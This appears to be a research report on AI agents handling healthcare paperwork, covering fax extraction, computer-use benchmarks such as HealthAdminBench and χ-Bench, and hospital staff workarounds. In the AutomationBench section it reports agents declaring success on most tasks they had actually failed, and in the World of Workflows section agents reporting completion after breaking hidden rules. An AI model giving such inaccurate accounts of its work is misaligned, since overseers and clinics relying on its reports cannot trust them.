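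GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, also shows the gap between parts and wholes. Its 100 tasks use real professional PDFs from ten fields, including healthcare and insurance. Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf* explains that each task's marking scheme lists the facts an answer needs and common ways of failing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model met 83.4% of the criteria on average without tools and 85.5% with tools, which it could use, for example, to crop the images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them.

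The leaderboard on Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* page counts a task only if the answer meets every criterion. Claude Opus 5 scores 24%, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 27.6%, and the leader, GPT-6.1 Sol, scores 35%. Anthropic ran the test with its own set-up and a different AI model as judge, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the leaderboard. But Surge AI's own results for some older models show an equally large gap between criteria met and tasks completed. GPT-5.5, for example, met 76.8% of the criteria and completed 25% of the tasks. The 35% figure is a better guide than 85% to how often a person could use the result without correcting it, though it isn't a rate for reading faxes, because the tasks also require professional reasoning.

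Models also do worse when they have to work from pictures of pages. OfficeQA Pro is a set of 133 questions about historical US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 answered 67% of them correctly from text that other software had extracted. Claude Fable 5 scored 58% when Databricks, which made the test, gave it the documents as images. Anthropic notes that results depend heavily on the set-up, and the two models have different safeguards, so images may not account for the whole difference.

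### Confidence thresholds

One safeguard is a confidence threshold. The software scores how likely each value is to be right and sends any value that scores below the threshold to a person. A stricter threshold sends more values to people and lets fewer errors through. Suppose, as an invented example, that a clinic receives 1,000 faxes a day. At a threshold of 70%, 800 might go straight through, 24 of them with errors. At 95%, only 500 might go through, five of them with errors, and staff would have 500 faxes to handle instead of 200.

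This works only if the scores are lower when the software is wrong. Gardella and colleagues treat whether this is true of VLMs as an open question. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure. That finding was not about reading documents, but it is a reason to test a model's scores on real faxes before relying on them.

*Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation* (Stevens, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a threshold is used in a complete pipeline for medical faxes, which few papers do. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, receives reports of colonoscopies its patients have had elsewhere. A report may recommend another colonoscopy in three years, but the EHR defaults to ten unless someone enters a different date, and often nobody does.

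The hospital built its pipeline from software it already had:

1. A fax server receives the report, which then goes into a folder in the document system.
2. A machine-learning model checks that it really is a colonoscopy report and extracts the patient's ID, the report date and the recommended follow-up.
3. If the result meets the confidence threshold of 70%, it goes onto a spreadsheet. If not, the report joins a queue for a person.
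4. An RPA robot takes each result from the spreadsheet, opens the patient's record and enters the new date. It stops if it meets one of nine exceptions, for example if it can't find the patient or if a doctor has already set a date.

Before the launch, analysts checked the pipeline's work on 690 reports. The model passed 265 of them to the robot, which updated 188 records correctly, stopped at an exception in 74 cases and made three wrong updates. The three errors came from using an older report or overriding a doctor's change, so the robot's rules were at fault, not the model's reading of the reports. Of the 425 reports the model held back, 295 contained no follow-up date and 130 contained one that it had missed.

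The pipeline therefore missed about a third of the available dates. When the team made the model more sensitive, it began to extract wrong dates, which they considered worse than missing some. That seems sensible, since a wrong date could delay a colonoscopy without anyone noticing, while a missed one leaves the patient no worse off than before. Keeping the sensitivity lower left much of the work undone. Of the 16,563 reports the live system had processed by the end of 2024, 35% met the threshold, and the robot updated the record for 27%.

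A modified version processed 80,864 reports of the hospital's own colonoscopies, which came as text from connected internal systems, and updated 72% of the follow-up dates. The two versions differ in other ways, so faxing and scanning can't account for all of the lower figure for outside reports. Stevens and colleagues cite information missing from those reports and their own decision to give doctors' entries priority.

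### Finding the right patient

Even when a report is read correctly, it still has to be filed in the right patient's chart. Few published figures cover this step. *Novel linkage approach to join community-acquired and national data* describes a test in three practices that linked images to each practice's own patient records. A search for an identical first name, surname and date of birth matched 84 to 91% of the images. People working by hand typically matched another 8 to 15% of the total. At those rates, a clinic with 1,000 documents a month would have 90 to 160 that an exact search couldn't match.

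Looser rules can recover some of these. The researchers' program, for example, tolerated errors in the date of birth and accepted surnames that sound alike. Looser rules also make it easier to pick the wrong person, although all the apparent false matches the researchers reviewed in this test turned out to be right. They did not look further at the exact matches, so the figures don't show how often a document went to a different person with the same name and date of birth. Faxes are probably harder to match than these images because the software may also misread the name.

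An AI agent could use more of the evidence than a fixed rule does. It might notice that the referral mentions a knee operation and that only one of two patients called Maria Lopez has had one. If the charts don't show which patient is meant, the agent should stop, because a wrong guess puts one patient's results in another's record.

### What better models can and cannot fix

Better models have already made it much easier to read legible text in unfamiliar layouts. NYU Langone trained its model on 7,021 documents, nearly all colonoscopy reports, to extract a few values from one kind of report. The general-purpose models in the prescription and bowel cancer tests received only the image and a description of the fields, with no training on those forms. Small models are improving too. Khatri and colleagues trained one with 2 billion parameters that came within 0.05 of the best large model's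 score at splitting real financial files, so a hospital may be able to do some of this work cheaply on its own computers. Models should also get better at reading difficult handwriting, because people can still read many words that the models miss.

Other problems arise because the document lacks the needed information, which better reading can't fix. Only 395 of the 690 colonoscopy reports (57%) contained a follow-up date. If page three of a fax never arrived, a good model may detect the gap in the page numbers, but it can't supply the page. If a fold or black smear has removed the dose from a prescription, the best possible output is "unreadable". A letter with no date of birth may match several patients' charts. In all these cases, someone has to ask the sender for the missing information, and the reply may also come by fax.

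## Operating software that was built for people

Once a fax has become usable data, an AI agent still has to look up the patient's insurance cover, enter the details in the EHR and send the request to the payer. Staff do this by moving between several programs. An agent can use the same screens, or bypass them if the software allows.

### The computer-use loop

A computer-use agent consists of a language model, which decides what to do, and a harness, the program that shows the model the screen and carries out its decisions. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, describe the two as working in a loop, with the result of each action feeding into the next decision. In a payer's web portal, one turn of the loop might go like this:

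1. Observe. The harness takes a screenshot of the portal and sends it to the model, along with the goal and a short record of recent steps.
2. Choose an action. The model replies with a single action, such as a click 420 pixels from the left edge and 318 from the top.
3. Act. The harness moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. Check. The harness takes another screenshot. If the portal now displays a warning beside the date of birth, the model should correct the date before going on.

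The loop continues until the model declares the task finished or runs out of permitted steps.

An RPA robot finds each button through a stored selector, but an agent working from screenshots has to find it in the image. Anthropic measured this skill separately with ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 instructions to locate an element in a high-resolution screenshot of a professional program. On average, the targets took up less than 0.1% of the screen. Claude Mythos 5 found 87% of them, and an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 79%. An agent that misses can look at the next screenshot and try again, so a miss doesn't necessarily make the task fail.

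Memory is a harder problem. A long task can produce more screenshots than the model can take in at once, so a harness may keep only the recent steps and the model's own notes. If the model doesn't write down the membership number while the EHR is open, it won't have it when it reaches the payer's form.

### Three routes into old software

An agent can also work from a structured description of the screen, a middle option between an API and screenshots. This description usually comes from the accessibility tree, a list of the page's elements that browsers provide for blind people's screen-reading software.

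| Route | What the agent receives | How it acts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Records as structured data | It sends a request to the program | Someone must have built the API, and it may not cover everything on the screen |
| Structured screen description | A list of the buttons, fields and text on the page | It names the element to click or fill in | Many real programs provide an incomplete or unstable list |
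| Screenshot | A picture of the screen | It gives the position to click | The model must find every element in the image |

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared agents that used a browser with agents that wrote their own API requests on the same 729 tasks across three business platforms. The browser agents could use both screen descriptions and screenshots. For three of the four models tested, success rates were almost the same with either method. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed 79.9% of tasks through the browser at $3.97 per task, and 78.7% through the API at $1.22. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more tasks through the API (77.5% against 68.9%), at about an eighth of the cost.

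For simple work, then, a missing API makes an agent more expensive but doesn't necessarily stop it. These tasks were simple in that each involved one system and most needed only a few API requests.

Having an API doesn't guarantee that an agent can use it well either. Bechard and colleagues also tested agents that could reach the platforms only through ready-made tools, each built for one operation or a few. These agents completed 33 to 39% of the tasks. On ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT requests, even 83 such tools did not cover many of the tasks. A general tool that could send any API request recovered most of the difference.

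Some functions work only in the browser. ServiceNow lets an administrator act temporarily as another user, and the browser agent did this in two clicks. When the API agent tried it, the platform returned a success message but nothing changed, because the feature depends on data stored in the browser. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with access to both the browser and the API, reaching 83.0% on the ServiceNow tasks. Having both didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that often used the browser when an API request would have been quicker.

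A clinic has little control over whether its agent uses an API or the screens built for people. Its EHR supplier may offer an API, but the clinic can't add one to a payer's portal.

### HealthAdminBench

Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built *HealthAdminBench*, a test that closely resembles a clinic's prior authorization work. They observed administrative work for more than 100 hours, then created four imitation programs: an EHR, two payer portals with different layouts and rules, and a system for sending faxes. The patients are invented.

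Of the test's 135 tasks, 60 concern prior authorization, 60 concern denied claims and appeals, and 15 concern orders for medical equipment. In an easy task, the agent checks whether a payer requires permission for a referral and records the answer. In a harder one, the agent must collect the codes and documents from the EHR, submit the request in the payer's portal, then record the authorization back in the EHR. Sometimes the agent should send nothing, as when the evaluation supporting an order for a feeding pump has expired.

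Healthcare administrators helped design the tasks, and two billing experts reviewed a sample of 40 from the two larger groups. Bedi and colleagues divided the tasks into 1,698 subtasks, such as opening the patient's diagnoses, entering the right member number or attaching the right document. A program checks 1,177 of these automatically. GPT-5.4 grades the other 521, which involve free text such as the reasoning in an appeal. Its grades matched human reviewers' 93% of the time.

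An agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask, so the task score measures end-to-end success. This is strict, but a payer can reject a request over one missing document.

In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks (36.3%). GPT-5.4 passed the most subtasks (82.8%) but completed only 26.7% of tasks. Each model ran on its maker's computer-use software and received only screenshots as input.

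| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 60 | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| Denials and appeals | 60 | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Equipment orders | 15 | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| All | 135 | 36.3% | 26.7% |

Equipment orders were easiest, probably because they require fewer steps and little clinical reasoning. Most involve downloading documents, faxing them to a supplier and recording that this was done.

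Bedi and colleagues read through the attempts of Claude Opus 4.6 and found three common causes of failure:

- The agent left the EHR without information that it would need later. A payer's form might ask for something that nothing in the EHR had marked as important. A person would go back for it, but the agents rarely did and often ran out of steps.
- The agent avoided downloading and uploading files, even though it had the means to do so.
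- The agent forgot details from earlier screens because it hadn't written them in its notes.

The second problem seems to depend heavily on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 49% of the document-handling subtasks with a simple harness that Bedi and colleagues wrote, and 92% with Anthropic's software. With Anthropic's software, it was weakest at clinical reasoning (61%), such as noticing that a diagnosis doesn't match the procedure, and final actions (71%), such as submitting the form or choosing how to respond to a denial. It scored 96.5% on finding information.

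### How much the set-up changes the score

The harness also had a large effect on how many whole tasks the models completed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% with the simple harness and 36.3% with Anthropic's software. GPT-5.4 went from 5.9% to 26.7%. A poor result from one agent product is therefore weak evidence of what its model could do in another.

Replacing the screenshots with a structured screen description helped even more. With the simple harness, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.9% of tasks, up from 14.8%, and passed 89.7% of subtasks. A hospital is unlikely to see the same gain, because every button and field in the test had a clean, permanent label. Real portals seldom provide such labels, and updates may change them.

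All these scores come from agents that had written guidance on the four programs. For example, they were instructed to download all the documents before opening a payer's portal, and never to go back in the middle of a form because the portal would erase their entries. Such guidance consistently raised the success rate. The sample guidance in the paper's appendix also marks several of the EHR's tabs as "evaluated", so the agent can see which tabs count toward its score. The scores may therefore be somewhat inflated.

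Training on the same kind of work can make up for a model's smaller size. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on recorded attempts at 100 of the tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 14 of them, compared with six before training and nine for Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement over the untrained version is too large to attribute to chance, but the lead over Claude could be chance. The training and test tasks used the same four programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would work on an unfamiliar portal.

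The most detailed help was a list of steps for each task. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a leaderboard page, reports that such lists raise success above 90%. The paper doesn't confirm this, because its appendix explains that the lists served only to check that an agent could complete the tasks, and it omits the results. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how well an agent works alone. The sample list for the feeding-pump order tells the agent which document has expired and not to send the fax, so somebody had to solve the case before writing it.

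Newer models have scored higher, but on Anthropic's own version of the test. Steel.dev lists the best of the results Anthropic published in June 2026 as 51.9%, for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave the agents a file of instructions for each portal, ran each model once and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the free-text subtasks, including those in its own runs. The company warns that the scores aren't directly comparable with those on the published leaderboard.

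Much of the rise from 36.3% on HealthAdminBench probably comes from the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2% in Anthropic's version of the test, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.3% in the original. In June, Steel.dev had results only from Anthropic and the researchers who made the test. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't include HealthAdminBench, so the effect of the newer models on this kind of work is uncertain.

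### What HealthAdminBench left out

The imitation programs don't require the one-time codes that many real systems send to a user's phone. They also have no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs, and they don't log the agent out when it takes too long. A hospital's agent might encounter all three in one morning. An agent that reads and clicks better may still be unable to get a login code, because the payer may have sent it to an employee's phone.

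The programs also stay the same, whereas real payers redesign their portals and change their rules. Guidance written for the old form could then mislead an agent.

The fax system in HealthAdminBench is a web page for sending documents. The agent never has to sort an incoming fax or phone a payer, so the benchmark covers the digital steps of a prior authorization and only the easiest part of the analogue ones.

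The test is harder than real work in that each agent had only one attempt and nobody to ask. A clinic could let an agent ask a colleague before submitting a doubtful request.

### Why good steps make bad workflows

A HealthAdminBench task has 12.6 subtasks on average (1,698 ÷ 135). Errors add up across subtasks as they do across the fields of a form. If they are independent and the agent passes each subtask with probability *p*, it completes a task with *n* subtasks with probability *p*ⁿ:

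| Success per subtask | Tasks completed, with 12.6 independent subtasks |
|---|---|
| 82.8% | 9% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 99.6% | 95% |

The first row uses GPT-5.4's actual subtask rate. The formula predicts that it would complete 9% of tasks, but it completed 26.7%.

Part of the difference arises because tasks vary in length, and short ones are much easier to complete. If half the tasks had five subtasks and half had 20, the formula would give about 21%. The rest of the difference suggests that errors cluster here too. An agent that misreads the reason for a denial will probably also choose the wrong response and write the wrong note, so it fails three subtasks but only one task.

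Comparing the two agents supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 passed fewer subtasks than GPT-5.4 (78.4% against 82.8%) but completed more tasks. Claude's failed subtasks must have been concentrated in fewer tasks, since both agents attempted the same tasks and differences in task length therefore can't explain the result.

To complete 95% of tasks, an agent with independent errors would need to pass about 99.6% of subtasks, or all but one in 250. The requirement is slightly lower if errors cluster in the same tasks. If every failed task contained three failed subtasks, roughly as with GPT-5.4, the agent would need to pass 98.8%, which is still far above any subtask rate in the paper.

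Because subtask success rates compound, improvements matter most when those rates are already high. Increasing the success rate per subtask from 95% to 99% raises the share of completed tasks from 52% to 88%. An agent's end-to-end score could therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly without any sudden change in the underlying model.

### Why the same models pass 80% on OSWorld

OSWorld is a widely used test in which agents operate an ordinary Linux computer with a mouse and keyboard. Its current version, OSWorld-Verified, has 361 tasks, such as editing a document or managing files. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 51.9% of tasks in Anthropic's version of HealthAdminBench.

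The length of the work explains much of this. OSWorld 2.0, a newer test, also uses a Linux computer with a mouse and keyboard, but its 108 tasks are much longer. An agent can take up to 500 steps per task, compared with 100 in Anthropic's runs of the older test. Each task has a list of checkpoints. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 earned 72.9% of the available credit but passed every checkpoint in only 36.1% of tasks. The later Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the credit and passed every checkpoint in 41.7% of tasks. These figures slightly understate both models' abilities, because a task scored zero whenever their safety filters intervened.

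Claude Fable 5's score fell from 85% to 36% when the tasks were longer and it had to pass every checkpoint to get credit, although it was still using a mouse and keyboard on the same kind of machine. Weakness at clicking and typing can't explain a drop that large. A hospital or insurer will learn more about whether an agent can handle its work from the strict score on long tasks than from the older OSWorld figure.

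OSWorld tasks also don't require the agent to look up and follow an organisation's rules, whereas prior authorization consists largely of such rules. Two other tests include rules but don't involve a screen, which helps to separate the difficulty of following rules from that of operating software through a screen.

### Failing without a screen

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 healthcare programs that agents operate through structured tools. Its 75 tasks cover a clinic's prior authorization requests, a payer's review of such requests and nurses' long-term support of patients. The agent has to find the relevant rules in a handbook of 1,290 documents, and it can't undo a submission or a handoff to another role. The tasks aren't especially long for a person, who needs 21 steps on average and at most 40.

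Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code performed best of 30 combinations of model and harness, completing 28.0% of tasks. Chen and colleagues ran every task three times, and each agent succeeded all three times on fewer than 20% of tasks.

That second result is better than it sounds. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 28% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only about 2% of them. It did so on 18.7%, which means it largely succeeded on the same cases each time. The pattern was even clearer on payer reviews, where it succeeded on 41.3% of single attempts and on all three attempts in 40.0% of cases. This consistency would be useful to a payer that could identify those cases in advance and send the agent only those.

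Agents did much worse on two harder versions of the test. When they worked through all the tasks in one continuous session, as an employee works through a queue, their success rate fell to 3.8%. Earlier cases may have crowded out the details of later ones. When agents played both the clinic and the payer on the same case, even the best prior authorization agents completed none. Each side depends on what the other has sent, so errors compound across the two organisations as well as within each one. Institutions can avoid the first problem quite easily by starting a new session for each case. The second will matter more as clinics and payers both adopt agents.

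*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) covers ordinary office work in sales, finance, human resources and three other areas. An agent gets one instruction and has to find the right API functions among about 500, spread over 47 simulated programs. It doesn't have to operate a screen or log in. In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent must look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary for the team.

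In April 2026 every model scored below 10%, with Claude Opus 4.7 the best at 9.9%. The low scores are partly deliberate. Shepard and Salimans, who work for the automation company Zapier, made tasks harder when models solved them too easily, for example by adding misleading records and rules that override one another. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku scored 97%.

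Within five months, the best score had tripled. Claude Fable 5 reached about 17% in June. By September, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 had reached 26.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 31.4%. Fable 5.1 still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks.

Agents in this test usually didn't notice that they had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72% of its failed tasks, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Often an agent given a list of, say, 12 emails handled some of them correctly and then reported that it had finished. This is a failure of the loop's last stage, the check. A clinic that relied on its agent's own reports would miss most of the failures, so it needs an independent way to confirm that a request reached the payer with everything attached.

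Shepard and Salimans also wrote hint sheets to prove the tasks were solvable. The hints named the API functions to use and gave clues about the values to enter, but not the values themselves. With these hints, even small models such as Claude Haiku scored around 80 to 100%. Without them, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on the leaderboard, which uses a somewhat harder set of tasks. The small models could evidently carry out most of the steps, but they couldn't work out which steps the company wanted or where it kept the information.

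## Unwritten procedures and staff workarounds

A clinic has nothing like AutomationBench's hint sheets for much of its work. A clerk who has requested prior authorizations for ten years might know things that aren't in the clinic's manual. For example, she might know that one payer's general helpline takes an hour to answer, while another of its numbers takes five minutes. She might also leave an optional field on the payer's form blank because the payer sends back any request that has something in it.

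Tacit knowledge is what people learn from doing a job and use without having put it into words. Some of it is easy to state once somebody asks, like the phone number. The clerk would find it much harder to explain how she tells from a denial's wording that a call will work better than an appeal. A clinic can add the number to an AI agent's instructions the same day, but not a judgement that nobody has managed to describe.

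### The written procedure and the actual work

The classic study of this gap, *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983), draws on staff conversations that a Xerox researcher recorded in 1979 in the accounting office of a large corporation. It first sets out the official procedure, in which staff match each supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, check the figures, pay, and file the papers together.

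A clerk received an overdue invoice for two items from an order of eight. The purchase order was missing. The files showed payment for two other items and nothing for the remaining four, yet the supplier said that this invoice was the last. The clerk and her supervisor searched the files until the clerk noticed that one paid invoice was only a second page, and that the tax on it didn't fit the item listed. The missing first page must have covered the other four items, so the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier and offer to pay the overdue invoice in exchange for the missing page.

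Staff in such cases pay as though the record were complete and fill in the documents afterwards, so the purchase looks orderly to anyone who later opens the file. Suchman concluded that a procedure describes what the result should look like, and staff work out how to reach it in each case. She called this "practical action", and her later work made the idea famous as "situated action".

Fikes and Henderson (1980), two AI researchers at Xerox, had similarly argued that office work differs from running a computer program because workers often have to plan and solve problems to determine what to do. This is a reason to expect more from AI agents than from RPA robots, since a language model can plan. Suchman thought full automation of such work "neither possible nor desirable". That judgement deserves less weight now that software can read an invoice and notice that the tax is wrong. But the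 clerk also needed a supervisor who could authorise the trade and a supplier willing to accept it.

The sociologists Anselm Strauss and Susan Leigh Star called this kind of effort articulation work. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) quotes a definition of the term: "all the coordinating and negotiating necessary to get the work at hand done." The call to the supplier is an example. A process diagram would show the invoice and the payment, but probably not the call.

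Alter's own theory treats a workaround as a decision. Someone meets an obstacle to a goal and thinks of ways around it. They weigh the benefits against the drawbacks and risks, including the risk that a manager will notice, and choose one or give up. Their choice may affect other people. In one of Alter's examples, call-centre staff at insurers had to fill in every field before the system would quote a price. They typed in dummy data, which got the customer a quote but made the company's records less accurate.

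Alter's definition covers everything from a quick fix to fraud. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers have sometimes used "workaround" for different phenomena. Counts of workarounds from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### Workarounds in hospitals

The best-documented hospital example is barcode scanning. Before giving a drug, a nurse should scan the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software warns of any mismatch. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings and analysed a month of records from four of the hospitals.

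The study found 15 types of workaround. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes and carts, or wore them on their belts, so that they could scan without going to the bed. Some scanned one package several times when a dose required several packages. In the month of records studied, nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of drugs and 4.2% of patients.

Koppel and colleagues identified 31 causes of the workarounds, most of them mundane. Batteries died, patients chewed their wristbands, and carts didn't fit through doors. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some of the drug barcodes and made them unreadable. The system still helped nurses catch problems, and in one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 warnings apparently led them to change what they were doing. The hardware has improved since, but *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode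 Technologies*, a 2025 review, found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work could easily undermine its benefits.

Staff also still use paper alongside the EHR. Medical Xpress' *Can pen and paper help make electronic medical records better?* (2009) describes a study led by Jason Saleem at a veterans' hospital in Indianapolis, which recorded 125 uses of paper by 20 staff. The most common reasons were efficiency and ease of use, followed by memory and the need to alert somebody to new information. In *Paper- and computer-based workarounds to electronic health record use*, Flanagan, Saleem and Millitello (2013) observed 120 staff in 11 clinics and found that efficiency, memory and awareness were again the main reasons for workarounds. They concluded that EHRs were unlikely ever to replace all paper memory aids. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it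 looks, because the later one reused the earlier one's categories and Saleem worked on both.

Other workarounds take place inside the software. *Paper Persistence and Computer-based Workarounds with the Electronic Health Record* (Saleem, Flanagan and colleagues, 2011) reports on 54 staff at two veterans' medical centres. One type of problem it describes is "no correct path", where the program didn't offer what the user wanted to do. A doctor about to prescribe a drug to help a patient stop smoking couldn't find it among the options in a reminder. To clear the reminder, he clicked an option stating that the patient would get treatment elsewhere, which was untrue.

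*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) found 11 workarounds still in use in one department of a Dutch hospital more than two years after it had introduced its EHR. One nurse emptied a catheter bag at 11 pm but recorded the time as 9:59 pm because the system closed the day at 10. A doctor made up data to get past a pop-up that blocked a prescription. Boonstra and colleagues say the workarounds persisted because doctors have the professional freedom to deviate from the system, and because the supplier didn't support the changes that would have made deviation unnecessary.

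### Which workarounds protect patients

Some workarounds add a safeguard. At the Indianapolis hospital, when patients arrived with high blood pressure, staff entered the reading in the EHR and also gave them a pink index card, which went on to the doctor. The record was complete, and the doctor had an extra warning. At one of the centres that Saleem and colleagues studied in 2011, a nurse recorded in the EHR that a patient had refused a bowel cancer test, then wrote the same thing on a printout because she doubted that the doctor would notice it on the screen.

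Other workarounds remove a safeguard. Scanning a barcode on a doorframe doesn't confirm which patient is in the bed. Nurses also muted alarms and carried several patients' drugs together, which made it easier to give one patient another's medicine.

The same workaround can both help patients and put them at risk. Koppel and colleagues and Boonstra and colleagues each describe nurses who left the computer cart in the corridor and took only the scanner to the bed. In the Dutch hospital that Boonstra and colleagues studied, this let patients sleep, but the nurse couldn't see a warning on the cart's screen. As a rule of thumb, a workaround is safer if it adds a check and leaves the record accurate, and more dangerous if it skips a check or falsifies the record. Emergencies are an exception, since a patient may need a drug before anyone has time to scan it.

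Koppel and colleagues listed the errors each workaround could cause, and Boonstra and colleagues reported what users believed, but neither study measured harm. In *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that workarounds often look beneficial but frequently endanger patients.

Efficiency and memory were the most common reasons for workarounds, so AI agents could make a large share of them unnecessary. An agent has no reason to write a blood pressure reading on a scrap of paper, and it doesn't get tired of clicking. It would still need the workarounds that get a busy person's attention. If it followed only the written procedure, it would record the refused test in the EHR and stop, and the doctor might never see the record. But somebody has to decide which workarounds the agent should keep, because an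 agent that copied everything staff do would also copy the false answer about smoking treatment.

### What the logs leave out

Training an agent on the institution's own records is unlikely to replace this work. Most enterprise software keeps an event log of who did what and when, but these logs record mainly the official steps. In the Dutch hospital, a nurse might ask a doctor in the corridor whether a patient could have a drug, and the doctor would say yes and enter the order later. The log would contain the order but not the nurse's question, and if the doctor forgot to enter the order, it would contain neither.

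Koppel and colleagues listed the evidence for each of their 15 workarounds, so it is possible to count how many each source helped to identify:

| Source of evidence | Workarounds, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Watching nurses at work | 13 |
| A formal review of how the process could fail | 13 |
| Staff meetings | 10 |
| Interviews | 6 |
| Override logs | 3 |

The comparison is rough, because the logs covered one month and the observations were spread over several years. But more months of logs would not have revealed the doorframe barcodes, because the system recorded those as normal scans. (Timestamps might provide a clue, for example if a nurse seemed to scan patients in three rooms within ten seconds.) Overrides did appear in the logs, but for more than three-quarters of the drug overrides, the only recorded reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan, with no indication of whether the label,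 the scanner or something else was at fault.

Logs also contain entries that are false or were tidied up afterwards. An agent trained on the Dutch hospital's records could wrongly learn that nurses empty catheter bags at 9:59 pm, and one trained on the accounting office's files would wrongly learn that the papers are always complete before payment.

### Rules hidden inside the software

Even a perfect record of what staff did would omit what the software does by itself. Large organisations add automatic rules to their software over many years, so a user who changes one record may trigger changes in several others.

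Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested agents on ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows running in the background. In one of their examples, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee without exceeding the employee's security clearance:

1. The agent checks that the employee is cleared for both items and assigns the first.
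2. The employee now has more than three items, so a hidden workflow lowers their clearance by one level.
3. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment that the employee is no longer cleared to have.
4. The agent assigns the second item. It has received only success messages, so it reports that the task is complete.

The full benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent had to complete a piece of work, which took 13 steps on average. The others tested whether models could spot a broken rule or predict what an action would change. Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 work tasks in a normal version, where agents saw only each tool's reply, and in a second version, where they also saw an audit log of every database change.

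| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it without breaking a rule | Without breaking a rule, with audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

Most of the apparent successes in the normal version therefore involved a violation. The audit log helped every model, but it also made each task about 1.6 to 3 times as expensive. One action in the paper's appendix produced 88 logged changes, and the model would have to read them all. Gupta and colleagues add that many organisations restrict access to such logs.

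These numbers probably exaggerate how often an agent would break a hidden rule in ordinary work, because experts built the tasks around such rules. With 50 tasks, a 2% success rate is a single success. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones would presumably make better use of the audit log. Without the log, a better model could be more careful, for example by reopening the employee's record after each assignment, but it would still have to suspect that something might have changed. The paper gives no human results, and a person who saw only the success messages might make the same mistake.

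### Ways to supply the missing knowledge

The most obvious solution is a written handbook. HealthAdminBench showed that agents can use one, but the χ-Bench agents failed most of their tasks despite having one. Skilled staff would also have to spend a lot of time writing the handbook and keeping it up to date. If it described only the official process, it would leave out informal details such as the clerk's phone number.

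Recorded demonstrations capture what people do on screen, including steps they wouldn't think to mention. Training on recorded attempts helped a small model on HealthAdminBench, but only in programs it had already seen. Another benchmark, Wonderbread, tests whether models can document business processes and apply them. Recording takes little staff time because people can work as usual, but the videos contain patients' data and someone has to remove bad habits from them. They also leave out phone calls and rarely show why a clerk left a field blank.

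Process mining uses software to reconstruct a process from event logs. It takes little work to start because the logs already exist, and it covers every case, including rare ones that an observer would probably miss. For instance, it can show that requests to one payer usually come back twice, but not why. It also has all the gaps described above.

Asking staff reveals workarounds that other methods miss. Boonstra and colleagues observed four of the 11 workarounds they identified and learned of the other seven only from interviews. Koppel and colleagues, however, found more workarounds through observation than through interviews. The difference may largely reflect how much observation each team did. Boonstra's team watched six people for about an hour each, while Koppel's team carried out 62 observation sessions and shadowed 31 nurses.

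People also don't tell interviewers everything. None of the Dutch doctors admitted to sharing login details, but five support staff said it happened. Suchman preferred recordings of actual work because people make their work sound more orderly than it is when they describe it. Interviews are fairly short, at 20 to 60 minutes each in the Dutch study, but staff must trust that managers won't punish them for their answers.

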